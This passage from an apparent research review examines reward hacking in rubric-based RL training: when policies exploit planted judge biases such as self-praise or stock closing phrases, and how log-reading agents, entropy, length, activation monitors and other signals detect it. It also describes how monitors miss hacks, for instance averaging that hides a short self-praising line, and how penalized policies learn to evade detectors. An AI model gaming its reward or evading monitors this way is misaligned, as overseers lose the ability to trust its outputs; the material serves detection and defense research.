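They propose that a policy discovers a shortcut sooner if the shortcut tends to occur in good answers. To test this, they take the answers from the first 60 steps and count an answer as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. If $s$ is the share of successful answers that contain the shortcut, and $u$ is the share of unsuccessful answers that do, the odds ratio is

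$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{s}{1-s} \div \frac{u}{1-u}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the shortcut is more common in successful answers, and a ratio below 1 means that it is more common in unsuccessful ones. Suppose a policy has written 1,000 answers, and half of them succeeded:

| | With self-praise | Without self-praise |
|---|---|---|
| Successful answers | 5 | 495 |
| Unsuccessful answers | 10 | 490 |

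The odds of self-praise are 5/495, or 0.0101, in successful answers and 10/490, or 0.0204, in unsuccessful ones. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 0.5. These are the ratios in the actual runs:

| Setting | Odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.91 | 91 |
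| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 1.09 | 116 |

Lower ratios mostly go with later onsets (rank correlation −0.83). The researchers attribute this to ordinary training reinforcing whatever successful answers have in common, so that the clean score helps a shortcut spread if it often occurs in good answers and works against it if it mostly occurs in poor ones.

The evidence for this explanation is weak, though. With only six runs, a correlation this strong, positive or negative, would appear by chance about 6% of the time. Two of the six points also come from the same bias. Deng and colleagues found that the onset can differ between runs of the same recipe, so repeating these runs might change their order.

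The clean score's effect also looks too small to explain a delay of hundreds of steps. In the invented count, a third of the self-praising answers succeed, compared with half of the others. If successful answers average a clean score of 0.8 and unsuccessful ones 0.3, self-praising answers average about 0.08 less than the others. The planted bonus adds 0.5, about six times that difference.

A simpler explanation is that some shortcuts are rarer than others at the start, which the odds ratio doesn't measure. A shortcut that appears in 15 of 1,000 answers can have the same ratio as one that appears in 150, but the policy has far fewer chances to earn the bonus with the rarer one. The researchers already use rarity to explain the two settings without hacking. This explanation also fits the results of *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), which multiplied how often a policy produced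 a flaw by how often the judge accepted it. The product correctly predicted the first exploit in all 12 mathematics runs with hacking in the paper's main experiment.

### Why the format bias spread slowly

In five of the six hacked runs, the shortcut's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps after the onset. The exception was the format bias on VerInstruct, where the share of answers with the shortcut took 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%. By comparison, the share with the lexical shortcut on HealthBench grew from 20% to 60% in 18 steps.

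The researchers suspected that the three-part format was harder for a small model to write. They directly asked the untrained Qwen3-4B for each feature 300 times and had the corresponding biased judge check the answers.

| Requested feature | Successful answers |
|---|---|
| Lexical | 100.0% |
| Tone | 98.7% |
| Self-praise | 95.0% |
| Format | 66.0% |

The three-part format was clearly the hardest for the model to produce, which supports the paper's explanation. But the model produced it two thirds of the time when asked, while only 30% of answers had it after 311 training steps. The policy may also have been slow to adopt the format because it affects the whole answer and may conflict with what the user asked for, whereas the policy can add a friendly phrase or a line of self-praise to the end of any answer. With only one slow bias, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

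### What a larger bonus changed

The researchers repeated two of the settings, lexical and format, with smaller and larger bonuses. The table shows when the shortcut became common and how quickly it then spread to 60% of answers in the lexical setting or 30% in the format setting.

| Setting | Bonus | Onset | Shortcut reaches 20% | Further steps to 60% or 30% | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
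| HealthBench, lexical | 0.3 | 133 | 139 | 29 | 0.79 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.5 | 91 | 93 | 18 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 1.0 | 70 | 80 | 20 | 0.87 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.3 | 316 | 171 | 140 | 0.88 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.5 | 301 | 171 | 140 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct, format | 1.0 | 262 | 169 | 143 | 0.95 |

On HealthBench, larger bonuses led the policy to start using the lexical shortcut sooner. After that, the shortcut spread more slowly with the smallest bonus, but no faster with a bonus of 1.0 than with 0.5.

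GRPO's advantage calculation helps explain why the size of the bonus matters less than one might expect. Suppose the clean scores of eight answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, and one answer of average quality earns the bonus. Its advantage is 1.18 with a bonus of 0.3, 1.69 with 0.5 and 2.26 with 1.0. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 less than doubles the advantage, because a larger bonus also increases the standard deviation of the rewards, which GRPO divides by.

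For the format bias, the earlier onset may come only from how the researchers define onset. The shortcut reached 20% of answers at almost the same step with every bonus, yet the onset moved from step 316 to step 262. A gap of 0.10 requires 33% of answers to earn a bonus of 0.3, but only 10% to earn a bonus of 1.0. If the researchers kept the gap thresholds fixed, as their description suggests, the gap reaches them sooner with a larger bonus even when the policy behaves the same way.

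These runs are another test of the odds ratio. The researchers report that shortcuts with lower ratios appeared later at every bonus size, but this does not match the listed numbers. With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the lexical shortcut had the lower ratio but appeared more than 180 steps before the format shortcut. Counting only the first 30 steps gives the same reversal at all three bonus sizes. The odds ratio therefore does not reliably predict which bias a policy will find first.

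### Finding the onset from the training log

Knowing when reward hacking began in a run also makes it possible to test detectors. The researchers built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language model with tools to investigate the log of a finished run. It receives the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics from each step, but not the clean scores, the bonuses or the name of the planted bias.

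One group of tools lets the agent read and sample answers, and another checks for known kinds of shortcut. The agent can also write its own Python analyses and keep notes on its hypotheses. Its search usually follows these steps:

1. It compares early, middle and late answers to see what has changed.
2. It picks a suspicious pattern and counts how often the pattern occurs at different steps.
3. It finds the part of the run where the pattern becomes common, then checks more steps within that part.
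4. It reads high-scoring answers from around that point to see whether the pattern is really being rewarded.
5. It reports an onset with supporting evidence, or stops without an alert if no hypothesis holds up.

In one trial on the HealthBench lexical run, the agent noticed the "feel free" closings, measured their frequency at several steps and narrowed the search until it reported step 91, the reference date. In a trial during development, an agent using a different model mostly compared the beginning and end of the VerInstruct lexical run and paid little attention to the middle steps, so it reported the final checkpoint, step 631, instead of step 116.

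The researchers compared RHDA with Claude Code, a general coding agent that could also read the files and write scripts. They also tested two simple monitors that had no tools and no memory of earlier steps. At each of 16 evenly spaced steps, both monitors read three of the policy's answers, including its reasoning, and one also saw the scores. The table shows the total error over the six hacked runs.

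| Detector | Model | Total error (steps) | Total distance outside the intervals | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA | Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| RHDA | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Simple monitor without scores | Qwen3.5-plus | 217 (three runs) | 172 | 3 |
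| Simple monitor with scores | Qwen3.5-plus | 300 (three runs) | 255 | 3 |

The better version of RHDA was off by 20 steps on average. Most of its total error came from the gradual format run, where it reported step 383 instead of 301, which was still within the interval. It was off by a total of 38 steps on the other five runs, compared with 158 for Claude Code. Both used the same model, so RHDA's specialized tools and procedure seem to have helped.

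Both simple monitors missed all three HealthBench runs. The phrase "Feel free to ask" looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when it starts to appear in most answers. A monitor that never compares training steps can't detect this change, and access to the scores did not help.

RHDA is also cheaper than Claude Code with Claude Opus. Over four of the runs, it used an average of 1.7 million tokens and cost about five cents per run, while Claude Code cost $1.56 per run.

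The agent was better at identifying when the problem began than what it was. On the HealthBench self-praise run, the version with the larger named model estimated the start to within one step, but it described the shortcut as a format template. On the tone run, it attributed the problem to longer answers. To repair the judge, a team needs to know what the judge is rewarding, so someone would still have to read the agent's evidence and the answers.

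### Missing tests

The study's most important omission is a test for false alarms. The researchers ran the detectors only on the six runs with hacking, although they already had four suitable clean runs, two without a planted bias and two in which the policy never exploited the bias. RHDA can finish without an alert, but the study doesn't show how often it would do so on a clean run.

On the HealthBench self-praise run, the detector using Claude Code with Claude Haiku flagged growing answer length at step 158, about 300 steps before the planted shortcut took hold. The alert may have been a false alarm, or it may have picked up a natural bias in the clean judge. In an ordinary run, a team wouldn't know when the shortcut took hold, so it couldn't use the timing to show that the alert was about something else.

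*BenchShield* (2026) tested a language model in a setting other than rubric training. The model read records of agents' work on benchmark tasks and judged which agents had exploited the grading. It wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest attempts and missed 65% of the exploits. It saw only one attempt at a time, so an agent that can compare training steps may do better, but that would need to be tested on clean runs.

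The test was also retrospective, so RHDA could compare early answers with late ones in which the shortcut was already obvious. At step 100 of a live run, those late answers don't exist yet, so RHDA might notice the problem much later than the starting point it can identify afterwards. This delay could be measured by giving RHDA only the first 100 steps, then the first 150, and so on.

The reported dates are averages over repeated trials, so early and late errors can partly cancel. The agent's development also overlapped with the test, since the failed trial that reported step 631 used one of the six evaluation runs. A fairer test would use new runs with kinds of bias that the agent's tools don't already check for.

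Natural biases are likely to be harder to find than planted ones. The planted shortcuts are mostly recognizable phrases or structures, and they earn a large, consistent bonus. But if a judge gives credit for one warning sign when the rubric requires two, the answers may contain no unusual phrase to count. The two-worlds argument implies that a detector can recognize such an error only if it has some information about what the criterion requires.

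Real judges also have several biases at once, a case the researchers leave to future work. If answers became longer, friendlier and more self-congratulatory at the same time, the agent would have to work out which of these changes the judge was rewarding.

All the runs used a policy with 4 billion parameters. A larger policy might produce the three-part format easily and spread it much faster, or learn shortcuts that are harder to describe.

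In these tests, the detectors' verdicts had no effect on training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), policies trained with such verdicts as penalties often learned to evade the detector, although better-designed monitors reduced hacking in some settings. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) also warns that penalizing detected hacks can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses.

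## Warning signs computed from the policy and the training log

A team can calculate some warning signs without a reference judge or log-reading agent, using the policy's probabilities, its internal activations, the saved verdicts or the text of the answers. Given the two-worlds argument, the value of these signals depends on how closely they have tracked outside grades in actual runs.

### The self-internalization gap

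In rubric training, the policy is given the prompt but not the rubric. At evaluation time, a team can add the rubric to the policy's instructions and ask for the best possible answer. The self-internalization gap, which Mahmoud and colleagues introduced, measures how likely the policy is to write those rubric-guided answers without the rubric. If training is teaching the policy the rubric's criteria, those answers should become more likely as training proceeds.

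For each of 300 prompts $x$ with criteria $C$, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes ten rubric-guided answers. The team then calculates the log-probability of each answer $o$ with and without the rubric, divides by the number of tokens $|o|$, and averages the difference:

$$\Delta_t = \text{mean}\left[\frac{\log \pi_t(o\mid x)-\log \pi_t(o\mid x,C)}{|o|}\right]$$

The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the two ways of answering become more alike. Here is an invented run:

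| Step | Log-probability per token, with rubric | Without rubric | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.90 | −0.40 |
| 200 | −0.45 | −0.65 | −0.20 |
| 400 | −0.45 | −0.72 | −0.27 |

At step 200, a typical token is 0.82 times ($e^{-0.20}$) as likely without the rubric as with it. By step 400, this ratio has fallen to 0.76, which suggests that training has stopped bringing the policy closer to its rubric-guided answers.

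The average gap would estimate the KL divergence of the ordinary policy from the rubric-guided one, $\text{KL}(\pi_t(\cdot\mid x,C)\,\|\,\pi_t(\cdot\mid x))$, if its sign were reversed and it weren't divided by length. Training libraries log a different KL divergence. Because a KL divergence can't be negative, Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the gap can't be positive on average. Dividing by each answer's length breaks that guarantee, because short answers then count for more, but this should matter only if lengths vary widely.

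In the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise early and then flatten will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. Under the weak judges, the gap came closest to zero in the middle of training and then levelled off or widened, while under the strong judges it kept closing until the last checkpoint. In every run, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak score, whereas the training judge's score always peaked at or next to the last checkpoint.

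The pattern also held for larger policies in the weak-judge medical setting. The gap and the panel's score peaked at the same step for the policies with 7 billion parameters (step 250) and 14 billion (step 200). With 32 billion, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's score at step 400, the final checkpoint. Stopping at the gap's peak would have left the panel's score at most 0.13% below its highest value. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training score would have left it 0.45% to 1.81% below, so even perfect timing would have improved the panel's score only slightly.

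The researchers located these peaks after the runs had ended, but a team in the middle of a run cannot know at step 250 that the gap has peaked. A team that waited for three worse checkpoints would stop at step 325, and might stop too early if the curve is noisy. The study does not test such a stopping rule.

The gap may work because the policy can follow the rubric better than the weak judge can apply it. When the untrained model had the criteria in its instructions, the panel gave it a score of 0.75 in medicine, higher than the policy ever scored without the criteria. If the policy learns phrases that only raise the weak judge's score without improving the answers, those phrases move it away from the answers it would give with the rubric in its instructions.

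The gap could close because the rubric-guided answers get worse. To check this, the panel graded 3,000 rubric-guided answers from each weak-judge run, covering ten checkpoints. Scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, so these answers did not get worse by the rubric's standard. They could still have changed in other ways, because both distributions come from the same changing network. For example, the rubric-guided answers could have become wordier without losing points.

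Length could also explain why the gap closed, because longer answers contain more predictable filler. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that answers grew more under the weak judges, where the gap stalled, than under the strong ones, where it kept closing. Length therefore can't explain why the runs differed, but it could still explain part of the early closing in all of them.

Each measurement of the gap takes 3,000 new answers and a second pass through the policy, but no judge calls. A training step in these runs produced about 2,000 answers, so measuring every 25 steps would generate about 6% more answers. The 7-billion-parameter runs each took about 576 GPU-hours, and 6% of that is 35 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, that would cost about $90, compared with about $430 for the panel's regrading by the earlier estimate.

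The gap can mislead. In the medical run with the strong judge, it kept closing to the end, although the rubric-free judges mostly preferred the untrained model's answers. The gap measures progress towards meeting the rubric's criteria, so it misses whatever the rubric omits. It could also miss a habit such as self-praise if the policy now shows that habit both with and without the rubric.

### Which criteria drive the updates

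If a run saves the verdict on every criterion, the team can see what each update rewards. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, start from the same kind of split that *CompoWorld* uses. With $g_{ik}$ for the verdict on criterion $k$ in answer $i$, and $\bar g_k$ for the group's average verdict, the criterion's credit is

$$A_{ik} = \frac{w_k\,(g_{ik}-\bar g_k)}{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k}, \qquad R_i-\text{mean}(R)=\sum_k A_{ik}$$

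Zhu and colleagues leave out the division by the group's standard deviation. They also prove that credits with opposite signs can cancel, which matters for monitoring. Suppose two of four answers to the chest-pain question say to call an ambulance or drive, and the other two name the warning signs without suggesting a call. In rubric points, before dividing by 9, the credits are:

| Answers | Call | Signs | Driving | Total |
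|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two that suggest calling or driving | +2.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Two that only name the signs | −2.0 | +1.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

All four rewards are equal, so the log records no variation within the group, even though the answers differ on the most important criterion. A count of such groups therefore includes both groups where the rubric is saturated and groups where differences on individual criteria cancel out.

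The credits can also show where training pressure is moving. In the next invented example, credits are averaged in absolute value over eight answers, again in rubric points. No answer recommends driving.

| Criterion | Weight | Met, step 50 | Credit | Met, step 300 | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 4 | 4 of 8 | 2.0 | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Signs | 3 | 4 of 8 | 1.5 | 4 of 8 | 1.5 |
| Medicines | 2 | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 8 of 8 | 0 |

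The signs criterion accounts for 35% of the credit at step 50 and all of it at step 300. If the judge accepts one sign where the rubric requires two, the whole update at step 300 depends on a criterion the judge misapplies. But the percentages would be the same if the judge were right and the policy were still learning to name two signs. The calculation takes almost no compute and helps the team choose which verdicts to audit first, but it can't replace the audit.

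CoCA also divides each credit among the answer's tokens, giving more to those whose predicted probabilities change most when the criterion is added to the prompt. This takes one extra pass through the model per criterion, and CoCA limits it to the criteria with the largest credits. A team could highlight the sentences that seem to have earned a credit and check whether they contain an explanation or only a statement that one was given. Zhu and colleagues propose the method for training, where it scored 4.2% higher on average than standard rubric training in medicine and science, but that result doesn't show that it works as a warning sign.

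### Which pressures spread a trait

Many unwanted habits, such as excessive length or flattery, aren't covered by any rubric criterion. To address this broader problem, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and others, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can remove those pressures.

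A simpler calculation, which is not Apollo Research's formula, illustrates the idea. Let $T$ be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if not. For an idealized policy that can adjust the probability of each answer separately, a small training step of size $\eta$ changes the trait's frequency by about

$$\eta\,\text{Cov}(T,R)$$

The reward is a sum over criteria, so the covariance splits in the same way. In the original chest-pain group, answers A and C are long and B and D are short. No criterion asks for length, but the covariance between length and reward is 0.1375:

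| Criterion | Contribution to the pressure towards long answers |
|---|---|
| Call | 0 |
| Signs | 0.075 |
| Medicines | 0.05 |
| Driving | 0.0125 |

More than half of the pressure toward longer answers comes from the signs criterion, because both long answers name the signs and neither short answer does. The call criterion adds no pressure, because one long answer and one short answer include the call.

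If a share $p$ of answers has the trait, and those answers earn $d$ more reward on average than the rest, the covariance is $p(1-p)\,d$. In the earlier self-praise example, 1.5% of answers had the trait, and the planted bonus gave them a net advantage of about 0.42. The covariance is then only 0.006, compared with 0.105 once half of the answers have the trait. The difference $d$ is a better early signal because it is just as large when the trait is rare, but a team can calculate it only for a trait it has thought to label.

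This calculation takes little compute if simple text rules can identify the trait, and more if a model has to label every answer. It can mislead because an update that reinforces one behaviour in a real network also changes others, so a trait can spread without earning any reward itself. The covariance also doesn't show whether a trait is harmful. Apollo Research reports testing its framework across RL pipelines, but it is unconfirmed whether the framework has been used with rubric rewards.

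### Entropy, length and repeated templates

The cheapest signals describe the answers themselves. Entropy measures how open the policy's choice of the next token is:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. If the policy is split evenly between two tokens, the entropy is 0.69. If it gives one of them a 90% chance, the entropy is 0.33. Averaging over the tokens of the sampled answers gives one number per training step, and the policy's probabilities are available during training anyway.

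In the 8-billion-parameter science runs of *Rubric Dropout*, average entropy over steps 300 to 600 was 0.295 in ordinary training, 0.347 with dropout and 0.356 with Block Dropout. The medical runs had the same order with smaller differences. *Rubric Dropout* links the low entropy to the late answers from ordinary training, which consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

These figures don't show that entropy gives an early warning. They cover a period after the reference scores had peaked, and they are averages over 300 steps because single-step values were noisy. Dropout also makes the reward more random, which could keep entropy higher even if dropout doesn't reduce hacking. With a single run, there is nothing to compare 0.295 with. Low entropy can also be desirable, as when a policy has learned that a patient with chest pain should always call an ambulance.

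Length is easier to interpret, and training libraries log it by default. The growth in average length is the ratio $L_t/L_0$, which was 5,778 / 2,086, or 2.8, in the medical run with the strong judge. The table compares this ratio with the change in overall quality, as rated by the rubric-free judges in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues.

| Run | Growth in length | Change in quality, 7-point scale |
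|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 4.1× | −2.26 |
| Medicine, strong judge | 2.8× | −0.95 |
| Science, weak judge | 2.4× | −1.65 |
| Science, strong judge | 1.6× | −0.31 |

Within each domain, the run with more growth in length lost more quality. A single threshold would not work across domains, because an alarm at 2.5 would flag the strong-judge medical run and miss the weak-judge science run, which lost more quality. The comparison is also biased towards length as a signal, because the rubric-free judges were instructed to consider conciseness.

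Once every answer reaches the length limit, as happened late in the *Rubric Dropout* science run, the length curve stays flat even if the answers keep getting worse. A team should therefore record the share of answers that reach the limit along with the average length.

A team can detect repeated templates by tracking the share of answers that contain the same phrase or heading and comparing it with the share at the start of the run. If the heading "When to seek help" appears in 6 of 300 answers at the start and 180 of 300 at step 300, its share has risen from 2% to 60%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. *Rubric Dropout* suggests that templates spread because generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across prompts, so a layout that satisfies one of them earns reward on every prompt that uses it.

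This count takes seconds on saved text. It needs answers to many different prompts, because answers to the same prompt share phrases for good reasons. A common phrase can also be correct. "Call emergency services now" is the right opening for an answer about chest pain, but it is a problem if it also appears in answers about dry skin. Some judge failures may leave no repeated phrase.

### Signals inside the network

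A model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it writes, might reveal a tendency that is hard to see in its text. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested this on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit how a task is scored. They then trained a monitor to tell the two versions apart by their activations.

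The monitor reads the last four layers. For each layer, a sparse autoencoder turns the activations into a set of features of which only a few are active at once. A linear classifier uses these features to estimate the probability $p_{t,\ell}$ that token $t$ at layer $\ell$ comes from the hacking version. The score for the whole answer is an average over its $n$ tokens and the four layers:

$$P(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{4n}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t} p_{t,\ell}$$

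The monitor flags an answer at 0.5 or above. Wilhelm and colleagues tested it on models fine-tuned on mixtures of the two datasets, which it had not seen before, and compared its flags with GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers. These are F1 scores:

| Share of hacking examples | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
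| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The scores are good, but it's unclear how well they measure honesty, because the classifier learned to identify which dataset a model had been trained on, and the datasets may also differ in style. The agreement with GPT-4o partly addresses this, although those judgments also come from a model. GPT-4o looked for answers that exploited a scoring method described in the prompt, whereas in rubric training the policy's prompt never includes the rubric. The study also didn't track a policy during training with rubric rewards, so it doesn't show that the monitor would detect when hacking begins there.

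Averaging over tokens can also hide a short trick. If 400 ordinary tokens score 0.30 and a closing line of 20 tokens praising the answer scores 0.95, the average is only 0.33 and the answer passes. Checking only the end would not work for every model, because when the models reasoned before answering, the signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's.

Once trained, the monitor needs little computation per token. Building it requires access to the model's weights, an autoencoder for each layer, and examples of hacking. The activations also change during a long run, so the team would have to check the monitor against newly labelled answers.

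A latent-space measure can work without examples of hacking because it tracks changes in the geometry of a model's internal representations. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes this approach among its methods for monitoring training. The approach could help because, according to the survey's theory, a reward compresses many qualities into one number. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can therefore earn the same score, even though the model may represent them differently.

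A basic measure of this kind, given here as an illustration, is the distance between the average representation of current answers, $\mu_t$, and that of the starting model's answers, $\mu_0$, divided by the spread $\sigma_0$ of the starting answers:

$$d_t = \frac{\lVert \mu_t-\mu_0\rVert}{\sigma_0}$$

In two dimensions, with $\mu_0$ at (0, 0) and a spread of 1, a move to (0.6, 0.8) gives a distance of 1, and a move to (2.4, 3.2) gives 4. If a separate, fixed model supplies the representations, the measure requires one pass over each sampled answer. The distance shows that the answers have changed but not whether they have improved, since a policy that learns to recognize emergencies would also move away from its starting point. The survey's theory covers human feedback, AI feedback and verifiable rewards, and the survey lists rubric grading as a setting where policies exploit evaluators,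 but this does not validate latent-space measures in rubric runs.

### When a signal becomes a target

The self-internalization gap tracked the panel's score so well that a team might want to add it to the reward. Zhu and colleagues tested a similar method, on-policy self-distillation, in which the policy writes answers without the rubric and learns to match the next-token probabilities it would have with the rubric in its prompt. This minimizes a KL divergence between the same two distributions that the gap compares, but in the opposite direction and on answers written without the rubric. The policy was Qwen3-8B, and the judge was GPT-OSS-120B.

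| Training | HealthBench | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 55.3 |
| Rubric reward | 47.5 | 60.3 |
| Self-distillation | 30.6 | 50.4 |
| Rubric reward and self-distillation | 42.1 | 56.7 |

Imitating its rubric-guided self made the policy worse than no training at all, and it cancelled most of the benefit of the rubric reward. Zhu and colleagues show how this can happen even when the rubric-guided version is better. For an idealized choice among a few options, a small step towards the rubric-guided probabilities changes the expected reward in proportion to

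$$\text{Cov}\left(R,\ \log\frac{\pi(a\mid x,C)}{\pi(a\mid x)}\right)$$

where the covariance is over the policy's ordinary choices $a$. In this invented case, two wordings of the urgent advice are equally good:

| Option | Reward | Probability without rubric | Probability with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Call an ambulance" | 1 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| "Call emergency services" | 1 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| "See a doctor soon" | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

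The rubric raises the expected reward from 0.60 to 0.70, but the covariance is −0.24. Training pushes hardest against the second wording, and some of the probability that wording loses goes to the bad option. So a small step towards the better distribution lowers the reward. The gap can still be informative if it is only measured, because then it doesn't affect what the policy learns.

Penalizing the hacks that a monitor detects can also teach a policy to evade the monitor. Instead of penalizing flagged answers, Hu and colleagues' method, GRAFT, confines what the policy learns from them to a separate set of parameters, which is removed after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this prevented hacks, including some that the monitors couldn't detect. The experiments don't show that the method works with rubric rewards.

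Choosing a checkpoint with a signal applies far less optimization pressure than training on the signal, because a run may offer only 20 candidates. Selection still makes the signal less reliable at the chosen checkpoint. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and each measurement had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.010, the best-looking one would appear about 0.019 better than average by luck. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If an alarm goes off wrongly at 5% of healthy checkpoints and a run stops at its first alarm, 20 independent checks would stop 64% of healthy runs.

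Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes error due to luck, but not errors in the signal that affect every prompt. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap would favour a late checkpoint on any set of prompts, because the rubric's omissions affect them all. The chosen checkpoint therefore needs a different kind of check, such as a rubric-free comparison with the starting model.
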